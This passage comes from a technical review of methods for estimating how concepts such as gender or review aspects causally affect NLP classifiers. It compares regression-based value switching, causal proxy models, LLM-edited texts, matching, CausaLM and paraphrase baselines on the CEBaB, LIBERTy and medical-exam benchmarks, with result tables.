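Lemberger and Saillenfest fill this gap by replacing the part that erasure deletes. Suppose two sentences about women have the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 2), and two about men have (−1, 0) and (−1, 2). The average is (2, 1) for women and (−1, 1) for men. These differ only in the first number, so erasure deletes it and keeps the second.

To switch the vector (3, 2) from a sentence about a woman to one about a man, the analyst keeps the 2 and replaces the 3 with −1, the first number that goes with 2 in sentences about men. The switched vector is (−1, 2). With real data, the analyst fits a separate linear regression for each value of the concept to predict the deleted part of a vector from the part that remains. The sign of the difference between the head's outputs on the switched and original vectors shows whether the switch raises or lowers the output.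 The method also works for concepts with more than two values.

They tested this on EEEC+, their extension of the sentences about people's moods, which has 40,000 sentences in each version. They compared the classifier's prediction for a switched vector with its prediction for the vector of the rewritten sentence. For gender, the predictions agreed 83% of the time in the balanced version, but only 72% when gender was correlated with mood in the training data. The switched vectors were therefore less reliable for the more biased classifier.

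They also applied the method to the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, with a linear classifier on BERT vectors. These are the average changes in the predicted number of stars.

| Aspect | Bad to good, measured | Bad to good, estimated | Bad to unmentioned, measured | Bad to unmentioned, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.83 | +2.15 | +0.93 | +0.86 |
| Service | +1.36 | +2.02 | +0.84 | +0.85 |
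| Ambiance | +1.24 | +1.73 | +0.76 | +1.15 |
| Noise | +0.73 | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.20 |

The estimates all have the correct sign, but the one for switching service is almost 50% too high. The method is much weaker on individual reviews. It estimated the direction of individual effects poorly, with a cosine distance of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for matching on aspect labels and 1.00 for random estimates. It estimated their size better than matching did, with a norm difference of 0.41 compared with 0.49.

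The sign of each change can reveal patterns that an average of unsigned changes would hide. For example, one classifier predicts people's occupations from their online biographies. Among the men's biographies that it correctly labelled as interior designers after the gender was switched to female, 38% had been labelled as architects before. Among the women's biographies that it correctly labelled as surgeons after the gender was switched to male, 11% had been labelled as physicians before.

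### Training a copy on pairs of texts

Wu and colleagues train causal proxy models on pairs of texts to predict what the classifier would output after an edit, so no one has to edit a text to get an explanation. The restaurant data contains 19,684 training pairs that people made by editing texts.

If nobody has edited the texts, the analyst can pair separate reviews that agree on every labelled aspect except one. This method gave 74,574 pairs, which cost less than edited texts but led to larger errors.

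The proxy can also replace the classifier. The proxies for RoBERTa trained on human edits scored 0.71 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy averaged over the classes, compared with 0.70 for the original. So a developer could deploy the proxy and use it to explain its own predictions.

Each classifier needs its own proxy, which is a burden when comparing many classifiers. In these experiments, every proxy started from a copy of the original classifier's weights. Training a proxy requires only the original's outputs, so an analyst who can query the classifier but can't access its weights could start from another encoder. However, the published errors may not apply then.

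### Editing texts and matching them

Both remaining methods work with any classifier that accepts a text and returns an answer. To edit a text, Gat and colleagues first use a causal graph to identify the confounders, then prompt a language model to change the treated concept and keep the confounders fixed. If they want the direct effect, they also prompt the model to keep the mediators fixed. The estimate is the classifier's output on the edited text minus its output on the original. The analyst can reuse the same edits for every classifier they want to explain.

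Matching searches a collection for a real text that has the new value of the treated concept and otherwise resembles the original, so the analyst does not have to generate text when they need an explanation. The collection needs labels for the concept, which a language model can supply. Deciding what counts as a resemblance is difficult, because two reviews can use similar words but express different opinions of the food.

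Gat and colleagues trained an encoder to match reviews. For each training review, ChatGPT wrote some edits that changed the intended aspect and others that changed a different one. Training moved the review's vector closer to the correct edits and to real reviews with the same values for the other aspects, and further from the other edits and reviews. Matching with this encoder is up to 1,000 times faster than generating an edit.

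They tested these methods on the restaurant reviews. The cells give the L2 error, cosine distance and norm difference for a five-class BERT classifier, first using one stand-in text per estimate, then averaging over ten.

| Stand-in text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by a small model trained on human edits | 0.42 / 0.28 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.23 / 0.23 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.45 / 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.28 / 0.24 |
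| Edit by ChatGPT, shown none | 0.47 / 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.42 / 0.31 / 0.25 |
| Match by the specially trained encoder | 0.70 / 0.55 / 0.39 | 0.63 / 0.46 / 0.41 |
| Match on aspect labels | 0.81 / 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.68 / 0.48 / 0.43 |
| Match by an encoder trained to predict ratings | 0.82 / 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.69 / 0.56 / 0.50 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.96 / 0.62 / 0.49 | 0.78 / 0.51 / 0.47 |

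Every method in the table has a lower L2 error with ten texts than with one. Ten random reviews with the right value give a slightly lower L2 error than one review matched on all the labels. Any single real review has quirks that affect the estimate, and averaging removes many of these effects.

The choice of collection matters even more. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the collection, the errors for their encoder fell to 0.14, 0.10 and 0.07. The encoder could find good matches when they were available, so most of the error in the ordinary test arose because the collection lacked them.

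### Tests on texts with known causes

These results favour edited texts, but the reference texts in CEBaB are edits too. In January 2026, Toker and colleagues released *LIBERTy*, which has three data sets for testing explanation methods against counterfactuals that follow from explicit equations.

| Texts | What the classifier predicts | Test pairs | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with nurses | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work | 1,317 | 351 |
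| Posts on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 |
| Job applicants' personal statements | The applicant's quality, in three levels | 998 | 313 |

A program draws the concept values from the equations and their noise terms. It also picks a template, which sets the text's structure, and a persona, which supplies details such as hobbies. GPT-4o then writes the text with random sampling turned off. To create a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, updates the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and persona.

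Thirteen human annotators checked a sample and found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts overall, but only 85% in the personal statements. The equations are simplified, but this matters less than it would in a study of nurses or patients, because the benchmark only needs to show how a known change affects a classifier's output.

The five models being explained all date from 2024 or earlier. Three (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5) were trained on the generated texts, and two (GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1) were only prompted.

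Besides the distance between estimated and measured effects, Toker and colleagues report order-faithfulness, which measures whether a method ranks effects correctly. It builds on Gat and colleagues' condition that a method should rank one change above another only if the first has the larger true effect. Suppose one change has a true effect of (−0.4, +0.1, +0.3) on three class probabilities and another has (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.3, +0.2, +0.1). If a method estimates the first effect as (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1) and gets the second exactly right, its difference is (−0.1, +0.2, −0.1). Two of the three signs match those of the true difference, so the score is 0.67. Halving all of a method's estimates would not change its score, so the measure also suits methods that give importance scores on an arbitrary scale.

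They tested eight methods: five forms of matching, edited texts, LEACE, and ConceptShap, which scores the importance of concepts for a whole collection. They did not test adversarial forgetting, causal proxy models or value-switching by regression. These are the results for individual texts, where the error is the mean of the L2, cosine and norm measures.

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
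|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the classifier's task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edited texts | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (medical posts and three models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Even the best method gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. LEACE's row covers fewer cases than the others, but on the same posts and models, the average error was 0.59 for edited texts and 0.29 for the best matching method.

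Matching did better than edited texts here, the reverse of the result on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues argue that language models edit much as people do, which helps when human edits are the reference, but that the models have no access to the equations behind these texts. A model asked to change a nurse's gender has no information on whether the equations would also move the nurse to another department. Matching uses real texts from the same collection, which reflect such links. Its lead may therefore be smaller for an analyst who wants a direct effect, with the department held fixed. The matching methods also averaged three texts for each estimate, which may explain part of their lead.

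The success of the winning encoder is harder to explain. An encoder trained on the classifier's task tends to give similar vectors to texts with the same label. The closest match may then receive nearly the same prediction as the original, which would push the estimate towards zero. On the restaurant reviews, matching with this kind of encoder estimated the direction of the effect less accurately than picking a review at random, with cosine distances of 0.79 and 0.62. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task produced more meaningful neighbours, but this does not explain why the matching failed on the reviews.

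The lead also depends on the model. The cells give the error and then order-faithfulness, averaged over the three data sets.

| Explained model | Matching, encoder trained on the task | Matching, concept probabilities | Edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 / 0.88 | 0.34 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.59 |
| T5 | 0.27 / 0.80 | 0.38 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 / 0.75 | 0.47 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
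| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.49 |

The winning encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same labels, and it does best when the explained model is also DeBERTa. For GPT-4o, it is only slightly better than matching on concept probabilities. An analyst who can only query the explained model through an interface should expect results closer to the last row than to the first.

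The benchmark also tests how well methods rank concepts by their average effect over a collection of texts, which is closer to what CausaLM was designed for. On the medical posts, the erasure method LEACE put 62% of concept pairs in the right order for the three models it was tested on. Edited texts scored 43%, and matching on concept probabilities, the best method in this test, scored 87%. A removal method can therefore be more useful for averages than its individual estimates suggest, but these results do not show how adversarial forgetting would have scored.

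### A comparison condition for rewritten texts

Rewriting a text changes its wording as well as the concept, and a model may react to the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender. Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias.

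Their remedy is to make two versions of each text, one with the concept changed and one with only the wording changed. The analyst measures how far each change moves the output and tests whether changing the concept moves it further on average. The two versions should change a similar share of the words. In one test, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of the answers to a question, while those that changed 60% altered 14%.

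Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study of 100 medical cases, in which other researchers had concluded that models respond to a patient's gender and writing style. Only five of 120 statistical tests on two Llama models showed an effect beyond that of paraphrasing. All five were effects of exaggerated, expressive language on the smaller model, and none concerned gender. Asking the model the same question several times was not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing, because 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded the random variation between its answers did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

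Some effects remain after the comparison with paraphrases. In biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B chose "professor" by about 0.5. Few answers changed, because the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies. The share of changed answers was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with paraphrases. Detecting a bias this small therefore requires the model's probabilities, which not every interface provides.

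A concept may still affect the classifier even if its measured effect is no larger than the effect of paraphrasing. A small effect is easy to miss with 100 cases, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the test too strict.

Such a comparison would help interpret the sensitivity figures in LIBERTy, which add up the absolute changes in class probabilities after one concept changes, as CausaLM does. For the interviews with nurses, Llama's sensitivity was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts. Toker and colleagues suggest that prompted models have low sensitivity to race, gender and age because they were trained to reduce bias. But Llama reacted just as weakly to the nurse's department and seniority, so its figures could reflect a general response to reworded text. GPT-4o's sensitivity to race in these interviews was 0.72, the highest of the five models.

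Matching also needs a baseline, because two real texts always differ in many ways. An analyst can get one by matching each text to another with the same value of the concept and measuring how much the classifier's output differs. If matching to a text with a different value produces no larger difference, there is little evidence that the concept affects the output.

### What training to forget still offers

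Most newer comparisons leave out CausaLM. Gat and colleagues excluded all the earlier methods that simple matching had beaten on the restaurant reviews, so no one has directly compared adversarial forgetting with their edited texts on the same classifiers.

CausaLM's best remaining use is for concepts that are hard to rewrite. A language model can turn a complaint about a waiter into praise by changing a few words, but changing a review's topic from films to kettles leaves little of the original. In a test on tweets, Gat and colleagues edited the writer's apparent age, gender and job, but did not estimate the effect of the tweet's subject. CausaLM needs only a label for the topic. Matching is also difficult here, because there may be no kettle review that otherwise resembles a given film review.

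Linear erasure can also handle such concepts with much less computation, so it is the sensible first choice for an analyst with access to the vectors. Adversarial forgetting is worth trying if newly trained nonlinear probes can still detect the concept after linear erasure and the classifier's head is also nonlinear. It also suits a developer who plans to replace the classifier with one that does not use the concept, because the altered encoder is then part of the product.

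CausaLM has to change the encoder's weights, so it cannot be used on a model that the analyst can reach only through an interface. The analyst could train an open model to imitate that model's answers and apply CausaLM to the imitation. But the estimate would then describe the imitation, which may rely on different concepts to produce the same answers. With edited texts or matching, the analyst at least measures the outputs of the original model.
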